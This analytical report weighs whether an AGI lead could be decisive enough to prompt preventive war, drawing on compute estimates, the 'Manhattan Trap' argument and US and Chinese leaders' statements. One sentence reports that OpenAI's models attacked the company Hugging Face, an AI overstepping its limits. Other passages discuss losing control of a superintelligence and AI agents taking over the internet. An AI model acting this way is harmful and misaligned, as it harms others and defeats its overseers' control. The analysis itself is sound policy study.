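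These figures conflict less than they seem to, because a small percentage gap can equal a lag of several months. On Epoch's index, where leading models scored about 150 at the end of 2025, seven months of progress is worth 8 points, or roughly 5%. The lag in months is more useful to a leader thinking about war, who can use it to estimate how long the rival would have its best systems to itself. But a politician who hears that the gap is "3%" will worry less than one who hears "eight months, and the pace is doubling".

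The American lead in computing power is much larger, at about nine to one according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* One leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would let it do research 1.9 times as fast even if both had equally good AI. The United States as a whole could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in the economy or the armed forces. The lead in compute matters more as AI takes over research, because chips then do work that used to require people. This is the best reason to think that the gap could widen.

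### Could the follower copy the leader?

A lead in algorithms or models lasts only as long as the leader can keep them secret. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight. China could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy the algorithms, or train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Parrack adds that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves from a determined state.

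Some of China's present strength in AI may come from America. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. If the United States closed off these American sources, Chinese progress would slow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

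Copying might also become harder just when it mattered most. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so it wouldn't work on a model that a company used only for its own research. Stealing the weights would still give China an equally capable model, but it would have far fewer chips and so could run far fewer copies. If AI systems were doing the research, the side running more of them would start to pull ahead again. To keep up, China would have to keep stealing new models or build more chips.

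Copying is therefore a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive, but a weaker reason to doubt that a lead in compute would be. It also gives a worried leader something to try before war, since a state that can steal its rival's best model has less need to bomb the data center that trained it.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Disarming a nuclear state is hard because the attacker has to destroy almost all of its nuclear weapons at once. A single surviving missile could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five launchers survive, and the chance of destroying them all is 0.6%. Even with a 99% chance against each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%.

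AI might improve an attacker's odds of destroying mobile launchers by sorting through satellite images faster than any team of analysts. The attacker would still need enough satellites to watch the whole area, and weapons that could arrive before the launchers moved. The defender could respond with tunnels, decoys and more launchers. The defender's own AI, even if several months behind, could help work out which hiding places were safest.

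The weak point in this arithmetic is its assumption that each launcher survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on the command system might stop every launcher at once, so the attacker would need to succeed once instead of 100 times. Strategists therefore worry more about an attack on command systems than about gradual improvement in missile-hunting. States guard against such an attack by keeping critical systems off networks and by giving crews ways to act if they lose contact with their superiors. The attacker also could never rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so it would be risking its own cities on software that had never been fully tested.

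The political scientist Alex Weisiger, writing for Perry World House, finds it almost impossible to imagine rational policymakers attempting such a strike. Weisiger assumes that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop. Both are true today, but Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could change that, so the essay can't settle the matter for someone who expects AI to become that powerful. It does show how much AI would have to achieve, and an attacker would need to be very confident that it had.

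### Turning better models into power

A lead in AI would also face obstacles in conventional war. Weisiger points out that opponents in war avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist will lose some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which now looks brilliant, could have failed if the French and British had understood the plan sooner and moved forces towards the Ardennes to cut off and surround the attackers. An AGI might identify the best available plan, but that plan could still fail.

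The advantage of speed is limited too. Ukraine and Russia have answered each other's drones with jammers and nets, and little survives for long under so much firepower. An army that relied on AI-controlled drones would need a constant supply of new ones, so its factories' output would limit what its AI could accomplish. Soldiers would also have to test the systems and learn when to trust them. Weisiger thinks the first military AGI might have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find. Even a clear victory might not bring political control, as the United States discovered in Iraq and Afghanistan.

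Weisiger considers cyberspace the most likely place for AGI to outperform people by a wide margin, and cyberweapons don't need factories. Yet Russia has not managed to disable Ukrainian society with cyberattacks, despite having strong reason to use its full cyber arsenal. Because Russia's hackers were human, this is only weak evidence about what a superintelligent attacker could do.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the broadest historical argument against a decisive lead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, which were not always the leading inventors. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and engineering skills across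 its industries and became the dominant economy. Ding and Allan Dafoe found a similar pattern in the military effects of electricity, which were broad, came late and favoured countries with a strong industrial base. Mitre likewise told the Senate that the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than being first to a breakthrough.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread only as fast as people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. If AI spreads that slowly, a rival with a lead of a few months will have little time to exploit it before others have similar models.

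An important weakness of the historical evidence is that electricity could not redesign a factory by itself, whereas a superintelligence might design the factory, write its software and direct the robots that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. Later in 2025 they wrote an article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI soon automating its own development, and agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether such systems are coming soon.

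Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample to Ding's pattern, since a country needs only a few and doesn't have to spread them through its economy. But even the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was not decisive. The Soviet Union consolidated its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. The United States had few bombs at first and did not want another world war. A state with a lead in AI might also have too few weapons, or be unwilling to use them, for as long as its lead lasted.

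### The Manhattan Trap

If the sceptics are wrong and superintelligence would be decisive, racing to build it would be self-defeating, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*. The title refers to proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first.

They set out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, military capability must improve extremely rapidly or in a sudden leap. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or see what was coming and interfere. Second, superintelligence must be able to undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate.

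Both conditions also make loss of control more dangerous. A system that improves extremely quickly leaves its developers little time to test or correct it, and a race pushes them to finish before they have adequate ways to control it. A system that could defeat a rival superpower could probably also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government can't assume a sudden leap when it counts the benefits of winning and slow, careful progress when it counts the risks. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

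Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance superintelligence arrives in a sudden leap. Its makers would lose control 40% of the time after a sudden leap, and 2.5% of the time if progress is gradual. The overall risk of losing control is then 10%, which a determined government might accept. But a government that races because it expects a sudden leap should base its decision on the 40% risk.

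On the same assumptions, Katzke and Futerman also think that whoever controlled the system could threaten American democracy, and that rivals might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against the project, hoping to keep the war limited. The project could escape attack only if its rivals didn't understand its importance, didn't know about it, or thought they could win the race themselves.

The argument is strongest against a crash programme and weaker if a country gains its advantage gradually, for example by using nine times as much compute as its rival for several years. Katzke and Futerman concede that gradual progress could also be decisive if nobody else kept up or intervened. They consider this unlikely, but a rival might well hesitate to attack when each month's progress looked much like the last. Their hope for an agreement also depends on a superintelligence project being easy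 to tell apart from civilian AI. That has become harder to believe now that the clearest evidence of automated research comes from a company that sells its models to the public.

### What each view implies for a leader's calculation

In the break-even calculation, the two views differ first about *L*, the size of the feared loss. If a lead would be decisive, the follower could lose its independence, and *L* is close to 100. If the sceptics are right, the follower mostly loses rank, influence and some growth, and *L* might be 30 or less. A leader who agrees with the sceptics would therefore have no reason to launch an open attack, such as bombing the rival's data centres, even if the loss were certain.

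For a leader who believes in a decisive lead, the decision depends on *p*, the probability of suffering that loss. Four things have to happen: the gap widens, the follower fails to catch up by copying, the leading state is able to overcome nuclear deterrence, and the result is a disaster for the follower. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, *p* is 24%, well below the 33% that would justify an open attack. At 80% each, *p* is 41%, and attacking looks better than doing nothing. A fairly small change in confidence can reverse the decision, and the evidence from 2026 is too uncertain for a leader to know which figure is right.

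Perceptions could therefore matter as much as the technology, as Mitre told the Senate. Weisiger thinks that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers share the sceptical view, and that pursuing AI for military use becomes destabilising only if leaders believe the more dramatic claims about it.

The Manhattan Trap mainly affects the last step. A Chinese leader might think there is a 50% chance that the United States would abuse a decisive advantage. If the leader also sees a 40% chance that the Americans would lose control of the system first, and thinks this would be just as bad for China, the chance of disaster at that step rises to 70%. Even if Beijing fully believed an American promise of restraint, the chance would fall only to 40%.

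## What have US presidents and senior officials said about AGI since 2023?

Since 2023, American leaders have talked a great deal about how AI could help or harm the country, though they don't publish their estimates of *p* and *L*. Some call AI important, meaning it will matter a lot to the economy and the armed forces. Some call it decisive, meaning whoever leads in it will prevail over everyone else. A few call it existential, meaning it could end the country's independence or humanity itself. What each speaker proposed to do also matters, because even a leader who considers the danger decisive or existential may prefer racing or negotiating to war.

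### The Biden administration

In September 2023 Joe Biden told the UN General Assembly that AI held enormous potential and enormous peril, and that governments had to make sure they governed the technology and not the other way round. Kamala Harris, then vice president, went further in London that November. She described AI-designed bioweapons and very large cyberattacks, and said people call such threats existential because "they could endanger the very existence of humanity". She also used the word more broadly, asking whether it isn't existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm cuts off his health insurance. Her remedies were safety testing, voluntary commitments by companies and international rules. She presented the danger as one that countries shared, and did not suggest that one country's project might threaten another's survival.

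At the UN in September 2024, Biden said there might be no greater test of leadership than how governments dealt with AI. He expected AI to change how people live, work and fight wars, and he again asked for common rules.

A month later Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that focused more on rivals. He called AI an era-defining technology and warned that the United States risked losing ground to strategic competitors if it didn't adopt AI with "responsible speed". He ordered agencies to attract foreign talent, protect American laboratories from spies, and test the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The memorandum contains no plan to stop a rival from building AI.

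Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, launched the memorandum with a speech at the National Defense University. He worried less about who would invent the best AI than about who would use it. He said the country could have the best team and still lose because it never put the team on the field. His view is close to Jeffrey Ding's argument that the countries that spread a technology widely gain the most from it.

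Sullivan also acknowledged that experts disagreed about what would come next. Some expected AI to improve exponentially and transform the world within the decade, while others thought it had already reached a plateau or soon would. He said the government had to prepare for the whole range. A national security adviser who thinks a plateau is possible is unlikely to recommend a war to stop the technology, though he might well recommend spending money on it.

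Biden used his strongest language on AI in his farewell address in January 2025, calling it "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time." He insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in developing it, but he also wanted safeguards. Such language doesn't commit a leader to much. For example, in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) quotes Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, calling AI the most consequential technology in human history and then recommending cooperation as the best response.

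Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described what AGI itself would mean, which none of these speeches did. He was speaking to Ezra Klein of the New York Times in March 2025, after leaving office. He defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, and expected something close to it during Donald Trump's second term. He thought it would bring profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities, and that American leadership was therefore fundamental to national security. To explain why, he quoted John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech on space, which argued that the United States could help decide whether space became a sea of peace or a theatre of war only if it was pre-eminent there.

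Of the Biden-era statements, Buchanan's comes closest to calling AGI decisive. But his Kennedy comparison also shows that he saw the contest as a race to build, not a reason to attack. Kennedy responded to Soviet rockets by expanding the American space programme, and he did not propose bombing the Soviet launch site.

### The Trump administration before September 2026

As a candidate in February 2024, Trump told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". His example was a fake video in which he appeared to advertise a product, so he was not describing superintelligence. Within days of taking office in January 2025, he signed an order making it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

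Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at a summit in Paris that February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned other governments that buying technology from authoritarian states could give those states control of the buyers' information infrastructure, and he promised to block attempts to steal American AI for military use.

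Vance made a much larger claim in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. If he meant that literally, *L* would be close to 100. But he put it as a question, and the response he had in mind was to keep developing AI.

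In the introduction to *Winning the Race*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks describe a race for "global dominance". They expect the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. These advantages would be large, but a country could miss out on them and remain independent. The plan sets no target for AGI. It mostly covers building data centres, removing regulations and exporting American technology, with some work on testing models for national security risks.

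In August 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, wrote on X that "doomer" predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong. Under those predictions, the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence, which would make even a small lead decisive. Sacks observed that the leading models were performing at similar levels and that several companies were competing. Someone who believes this has no reason to fear that a rival will suddenly gain an insurmountable lead. However, Sacks wrote more than a year before METR published its findings on faster research at Anthropic, and the similarity of models in 2025 can't show what happens after AI takes over most of the research.

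He and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, have also defined winning the race as market share. They argue that America will have won if most of the world runs American models on American chips in a few years, and lost if it runs Chinese ones. In the break-even calculation, a race for market share is one of the cases where *L* is too small to justify an open attack.

Other officials used the language of war more freely. The Department of Energy, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, called AI the next Manhattan Project in 2025. Trump made the same comparison that November in an order setting up the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals don't quite match its makers' intentions. All three were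 arguing for a faster American effort. During the original Manhattan Project, the Allies also sent commandos and bombers to attack the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, but officials who invoke the project today don't mention those attacks.

The National Security Strategy released in December 2025 lists AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the technologies that will "decide the future of military power". It also makes it a vital interest that American technology and standards in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing "drive the world forward". Its clearest discussion of war with China concerns Taiwan, where the administration wants enough military superiority to deter a conflict, mainly because of the island's position in the Pacific and to a lesser extent because of its chip industry. This is the closest the strategy comes to linking AI with war, and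 it does not list a Chinese AI project as a target.

### September 2026

Trump said more about AI in September 2026 than in most of his presidency up to then. In July, OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down and worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

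A reporter asked Trump about this the next day. As Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he allowed that some guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", and said that losing the American edge would be a national security threat. Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's science and technology council, told the AI companies that if they didn't want superintelligence they could simply agree not to build it.

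On 14 September Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", according to ABC News's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which the country already had, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. Five days later he announced an "AI Force", which he compared to the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces created in his first term. ABC News's *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) found it unclear what the force would do. Trump wrote that it would look out for the "bad" aspects of AI, but that the existing criminal and civil justice system could catch these very easily. His description sounds more like police work than preparation for war with China.

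Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, found no official transcript that day and noted that news outlets' versions of the speech differed in places, but the main points are not in doubt. Trump announced that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" made it sound fake. He had also complained about the word in July 2025 and suggested "genius". He rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology, and said that the people warning that AI would kill everyone were the same people who had predicted death from global warming within 12 years. Borenstein pointed out that the 2018 UN climate report Trump seemed to have in mind contained no such prediction.

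Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump repeated that whoever wins super intelligence wins, and claimed that America was leading China "by a lot". He said that many people expected the technology to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, and that he wouldn't stifle it. He also promised to be very careful, to have the Department of Justice watch it closely, and to use law enforcement to "rein things in" if necessary.

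Before the speech, more than 20 countries, most of them European, had asked for binding safety measures. According to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026), neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea.

### How AI can be decisive and the danger a hoax

Many people who call AI decisive also think, like Katzke and Futerman, that the same power could make it catastrophic. Trump accepts a version of the claim that AI is decisive but ridicules the idea that it could be catastrophic.

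Trump's position is consistent if he thinks of AI as a very powerful machine, such as a jet engine. A leader with that view will accept that AI will decide who wins, but will find it absurd that people could fail to control it and that it may kill everyone. Trump also told reporters in Ireland that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, presumably because the winner could then set the terms.

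Trump may also mean less by "wins" than a strategist would. He has not said what the winner gets. At the UN he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Both made some countries much richer and stronger than others, but the internet didn't allow America to disarm Russia. "Whoever wins AI wins" could mean that the leading country will rule the world, which implies an *L* near 100. It could also mean that the country will have the biggest companies and the best stock market, which fits better with advisers who measure success by market share.

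Trump's claims that AI is decisive and that its danger is a hoax also both support building quickly and leaving the companies alone, because the first makes slowing down too risky and the second makes it unnecessary. He made both arguments in September in answer to people who wanted him to regulate the industry, so they are good evidence that he opposed regulation but weaker evidence of a settled belief about what a Chinese AGI would do to the United States.

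If Trump believes what he posted, he doesn't fear that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of its AI. That gives him one less reason for a strike, and the remaining reason is that China might win.

### The new name and what followed it

The renaming is poor evidence that Trump thinks superintelligence has arrived, even though the new name seems to imply it. The new term covers everything the old one did, including spam filters. As RTL Today noted, his administration had also already renamed the Gulf of Mexico and, in August, Lake Ontario.

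The broad use of "super intelligence" in American statements makes them harder to interpret, because researchers already use the term in a much narrower sense. If the US now announces a plan to dominate super intelligence, a reader in Beijing can't tell from the term alone whether the plan concerns chatbot exports or a machine that might overturn the nuclear balance.

Two days after the speech, Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. That morning he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and that China did too, The News International reported in *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. The White House announced that both sides would use the new name, according to ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).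 China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that made the change official on 29 September. Trump discussed the subject in a Fox News interview from Shenzhen in November, which the White House publicised in *ICYMI* (2026). Later that month he said that the term would be mandatory in the United States, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026).

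On 4 December he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and repeated that whoever gets ahead in AI first will win, according to the Russian news site Life.ru in *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). This is his most military description of the technology, but he was talking about America's superiority over China and presented the weapon as one that America holds.

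### The missing threat

No American president or cabinet member appears to have said publicly that a rival's AGI would justify an attack. Vance's remark about enslavement is the closest any of them has come to describing stakes that high, but he used it only to argue against pausing AI development. The closest statement on using force against China is in the National Security Strategy, and it concerns Taiwan rather than AGI.

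American leaders make such threats when they want to. In 2012 Barack Obama said that his policy towards an Iranian nuclear weapon was prevention, not containment, and that he would use force if he had to. He named the programme, the outcome he would not accept and what he might do about it. Nobody has made a comparable statement about Chinese AI. Trump has also threatened Iran. In the same UN speech in which he renamed AI, he warned that he could annihilate the country if it didn't agree to a peace deal, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump at UN* (2026).

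Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and China has hundreds, so Trump would have reason to be more careful with Beijing whatever he believed about AI. The United States is also ahead in AI, so if an American president declared that a dangerous lead justified an attack, the most obvious target would be the United States. Beijing could cite that declaration to justify sabotaging data centres in Virginia or Texas. An American official who privately favoured striking a Chinese project would therefore have good reason to keep quiet until China was close to overtaking the United States.

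The silence is therefore only modest evidence that American leaders would never attack. It matters more for deterrence, because MAIM requires China to believe that a bid for dominance would bring sabotage or worse, and Washington has not publicly warned it of this. A private warning could also deter China, but it would not appear in speeches.

### What speeches can show about the stakes

Officials have many reasons to talk about AI besides describing it accurately. A warning that China may catch up helps get money from Congress. A claim that nothing matters more than the race helps companies that want data-centre permits and fewer rules. A boast about a large lead before a summit may be a bargaining tactic. Officials risk little by making such statements, and the same official might make them whether *L* was 30 or 100.

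Some of these statements deserve more weight than others. Sullivan admitted that AI might plateau while urging the armed forces to adopt it faster, so the admission did not obviously help his case. Buchanan had left government when he said that something like AGI was coming soon, but he was also defending policies he had worked on. Sacks's scepticism about a rapid takeoff may have been sincere, but it supported his case against regulation, so it is harder to use as evidence of what he believed. Over two and a half years, Trump went from calling AI perhaps the most dangerous thing in the world to calling its worst dangers a hoax, so what he said in 2026 may be a poor guide to what he, let alone a successor, would believe in a crisis.

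Trump may mean every word, but he thinks America is far ahead, so he has never had to say what he would do if it weren't. Take the earlier example, in which an open attack works 60% of the time and itself causes a loss of 20. Suppose a president believes that a Chinese victory in AI would be a total disaster, with *L* at 100, but puts the chance of it at 10%. An attack would then avert an expected loss of only 6, which is less than the loss it would cause. If a Chinese breakthrough raised the chance to 50%, an attack would avert an expected loss of 30, and the same president would prefer it to doing nothing, even though his view of the stakes hadn't changed. So a president who sounds relaxed about China because he expects to win might still attack if he began to lose.

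Chinese leaders also hear these speeches, and have more reason to worry about them. An American president has told the world that the winner of AI wins, that America intends to stay ahead, and that he will encourage the technology rather than restrain it. If Chinese leaders take this as a serious account of American strategy, their estimate of *p* will rise, because it suggests that Washington expects a decisive advantage and won't slow down for safety. They have also heard him say that China shares his position, and have seen him host Xi at a state dinner.

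## What have Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders said about AGI?

Xi Jinping says much less in public about AI than Trump does. He rarely gives interviews, and most of what outsiders know about his views comes from prepared speeches and from readouts, the short summaries that the state news agency Xinhua publishes after closed meetings. Readouts inform officials of the leadership's priorities, but they don't record who disagreed or what participants feared. It is also often unclear whether a Chinese leader is talking about AGI.

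### One term, two meanings

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "in common use". The phrase can therefore mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that people use for many different jobs. China and the United States already have general-purpose AI, so no leader would go to war to stop a rival from getting it.

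The ambiguity matters most for a readout from April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能, to an "innovation ecosystem" for it, and to preventing risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that no Politburo readout had promoted the technology before. Heide translates the term as "general artificial intelligence", while The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) uses "artificial general intelligence". In The Star's translation, China's leaders seem to have adopted OpenAI's goal of building human-level AI, but if they meant general-purpose AI, they were telling Chinese companies to catch up with ChatGPT.

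The setting supports the modest reading. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* explains that the Politburo had met to discuss the economy, and that the same readout covers industrial self-reliance and electric vehicles. Within weeks, Beijing's city government published plans for carrying out the policy. Heide says they dealt mostly with finding enough computing power and training data for large models.

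Some evidence suggests a more ambitious goal. The state-run Economic Daily defined the Politburo's term as an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. That definition requires more than the chatbots of 2023 could do, but not human-level ability. The city also wanted research on reasoning, on AI that can act as an agent, and on "intent alignment", meaning AI that does what people intend. So the leadership probably wanted China to build the kind of systems OpenAI was building, but the readout doesn't show that it shared OpenAI's beliefs about where those systems would lead.

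Even the warning about risk is ambiguous. It could refer to losing control of AGI or to chatbots spreading politically unwelcome ideas. The city's plans required security assessments for models with "social mobilisation capabilities", or the power to sway public opinion, so at least some officials had the political danger in mind.

American policy can be misread too. A commentary on the website China-US Focus describes an order Trump signed in 2019 as part of an American strategy for leadership in AGI, though the order concerned AI in general. A Chinese official who read American policy this way would think Washington began pursuing AGI years before it did.

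### Xi's two study sessions

Within the Party, Xi has discussed AI at greatest length at Politburo study sessions, where an expert lectures the leadership for part of a two-hour meeting and Xi then speaks. The Politburo holds these sessions about every six weeks. It devoted one to AI in October 2018 and the next in April 2025. At that rate, it held more than fifty sessions on other subjects in between. Xi may well have heard about AI in other ways, but a leader who thought the country's survival depended on AI might have asked for a second lecture sooner.

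In a 2018 speech, Xi called AI an important strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. He urged scientists to explore the field's uncharted frontier and make disruptive breakthroughs. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats the speech as a blueprint that presupposed AGI, while acknowledging that Xi didn't use the term. But politicians often ask scientists for breakthroughs, and Xi's request could apply as well to improvements in computer vision as to AGI.

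The 2025 session came three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American investors with a model that rivalled the best American ones. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) outlines Xi's speech. He called AI a strategic technology that was changing how people work and live. He wanted China to face up to where it was behind, master advanced chips and basic software, and be "strongly oriented toward applications". He said China's strengths were its data, its industry, its large market and the many uses it could find for AI.

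Xi also told the Politburo that China should 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates this as seizing a critical moment to "win superiority", Jamestown as seizing "the decisive opportunity", and Sinocism's *April Politburo study session* as seizing the initiative and gaining the advantage. "Superiority" and "decisive" make it sound as if Xi expects a decisive strategic advantage, but nothing in the Chinese requires the word "decisive", and Sinocism's version could describe ordinary commercial competition. The phrase shows that Xi sees a first-mover advantage in AI, but not how large or lasting he thinks it is.

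Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and he called for systems to monitor it, warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies. He wanted AI to be "controllable", which can mean that people can stop it. But when he used a similar term for chips and software, he meant that foreigners should not be able to cut off China's supply. Jamestown thinks that when officials call for "controllable" AI, they also want the Party to shape what it does. Readers who worry mainly about rogue superintelligence can easily overestimate how much Chinese leaders share that concern.

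Specialists interpreted the readout differently. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, was struck by how little the Party's message had changed even though the technology had been transformed. The readout doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or large language models. Another contributor concluded that for Xi and the Politburo it was "game on for AI supremacy". ChinaTalk called the text one of very few direct statements by Xi on AI, so experts had little else to check their interpretations against.

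### AGI in the plans

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The numerical targets are for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Because these targets measure adoption, China could meet them without building anything close to AGI.

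Jamestown nevertheless argues that the plan made AGI a goal of national policy, because it calls for foundation models for science, "AI-native" companies and agents throughout the economy. The plan does predict that AI will profoundly change society and bring a revolutionary leap in productivity. But the passages Jamestown quotes don't contain the term 通用人工智能 (AGI), so the claim depends on treating advanced models and agents as a form of AGI, a definition broad enough that many American banks would also be pursuing it.

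China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, uses the term AGI (通用人工智能). One sentence encourages innovation in several technologies, including AI agents and robots, and then calls for exploring ways to develop AGI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and infers that the planners probably don't understand what AGI would mean.

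A commenter replied that the term had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" AI is a better translation. But the more ambitious reading is easier to defend here than it was in 2023. By 2026 Chinese companies had released many general-purpose models, so planners had no obvious need to explore how to develop one and were more likely thinking of something that didn't exist yet.

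Another comment on the post stressed that five-year plans set the government's top-level priorities and usually affect officials' chances of promotion. Even a short phrase in a plan can therefore lead provinces to spend money. Still, "explore" is one of the weaker verbs in Chinese planning, and officials tend to use it when they want research but aren't ready to commit to a result.

### What leaders tell foreign audiences

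Chinese leaders speak more about the dangers of AI to foreign audiences. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said of AI that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries could become a "grey rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He meant danger from the race itself and didn't suggest that an American victory would threaten China's existence.

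Premier Li Qiang addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. He said that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, which is one of the clearest official complaints about an AI monopoly. Geopolitechs' *2025 World Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, to counter this, he asked countries to make AI available to everyone, innovate together and govern the technology jointly, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. According to DW, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed the agreement creating the organization a year later.

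Xi gave the keynote himself in July 2026. In *Full text*, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Trump did at the UN two months later. Xi also asked how humans should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions. These questions suggest that he sees AI as more than another industrial tool, though a speechwriter may have chosen the phrase "thinking machines".

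Xi also urged governments to keep AI under human control and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to China Daily's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). American officials cite national security to justify limits on chip sales to China, so Xi had an obvious reason to object. Having taken this position publicly, he would find it awkward to declare a foreign AI project a threat to national survival, even if he believed it was one.

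When Xi met Trump in Washington in September, he again said that AI should stay under human control. ABC News reported him saying that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" and make it serve people's well-being. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more.

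Xi's remark makes it harder to argue that Beijing is unaware of the danger of losing control of AI. But he had used the same words in July, so they are an established official line rather than a response to new alarm. They also don't specify who should have control, so they wouldn't rule out an American superintelligence that people in Washington controlled perfectly and used to force concessions from Beijing.

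### Does Beijing want AGI?

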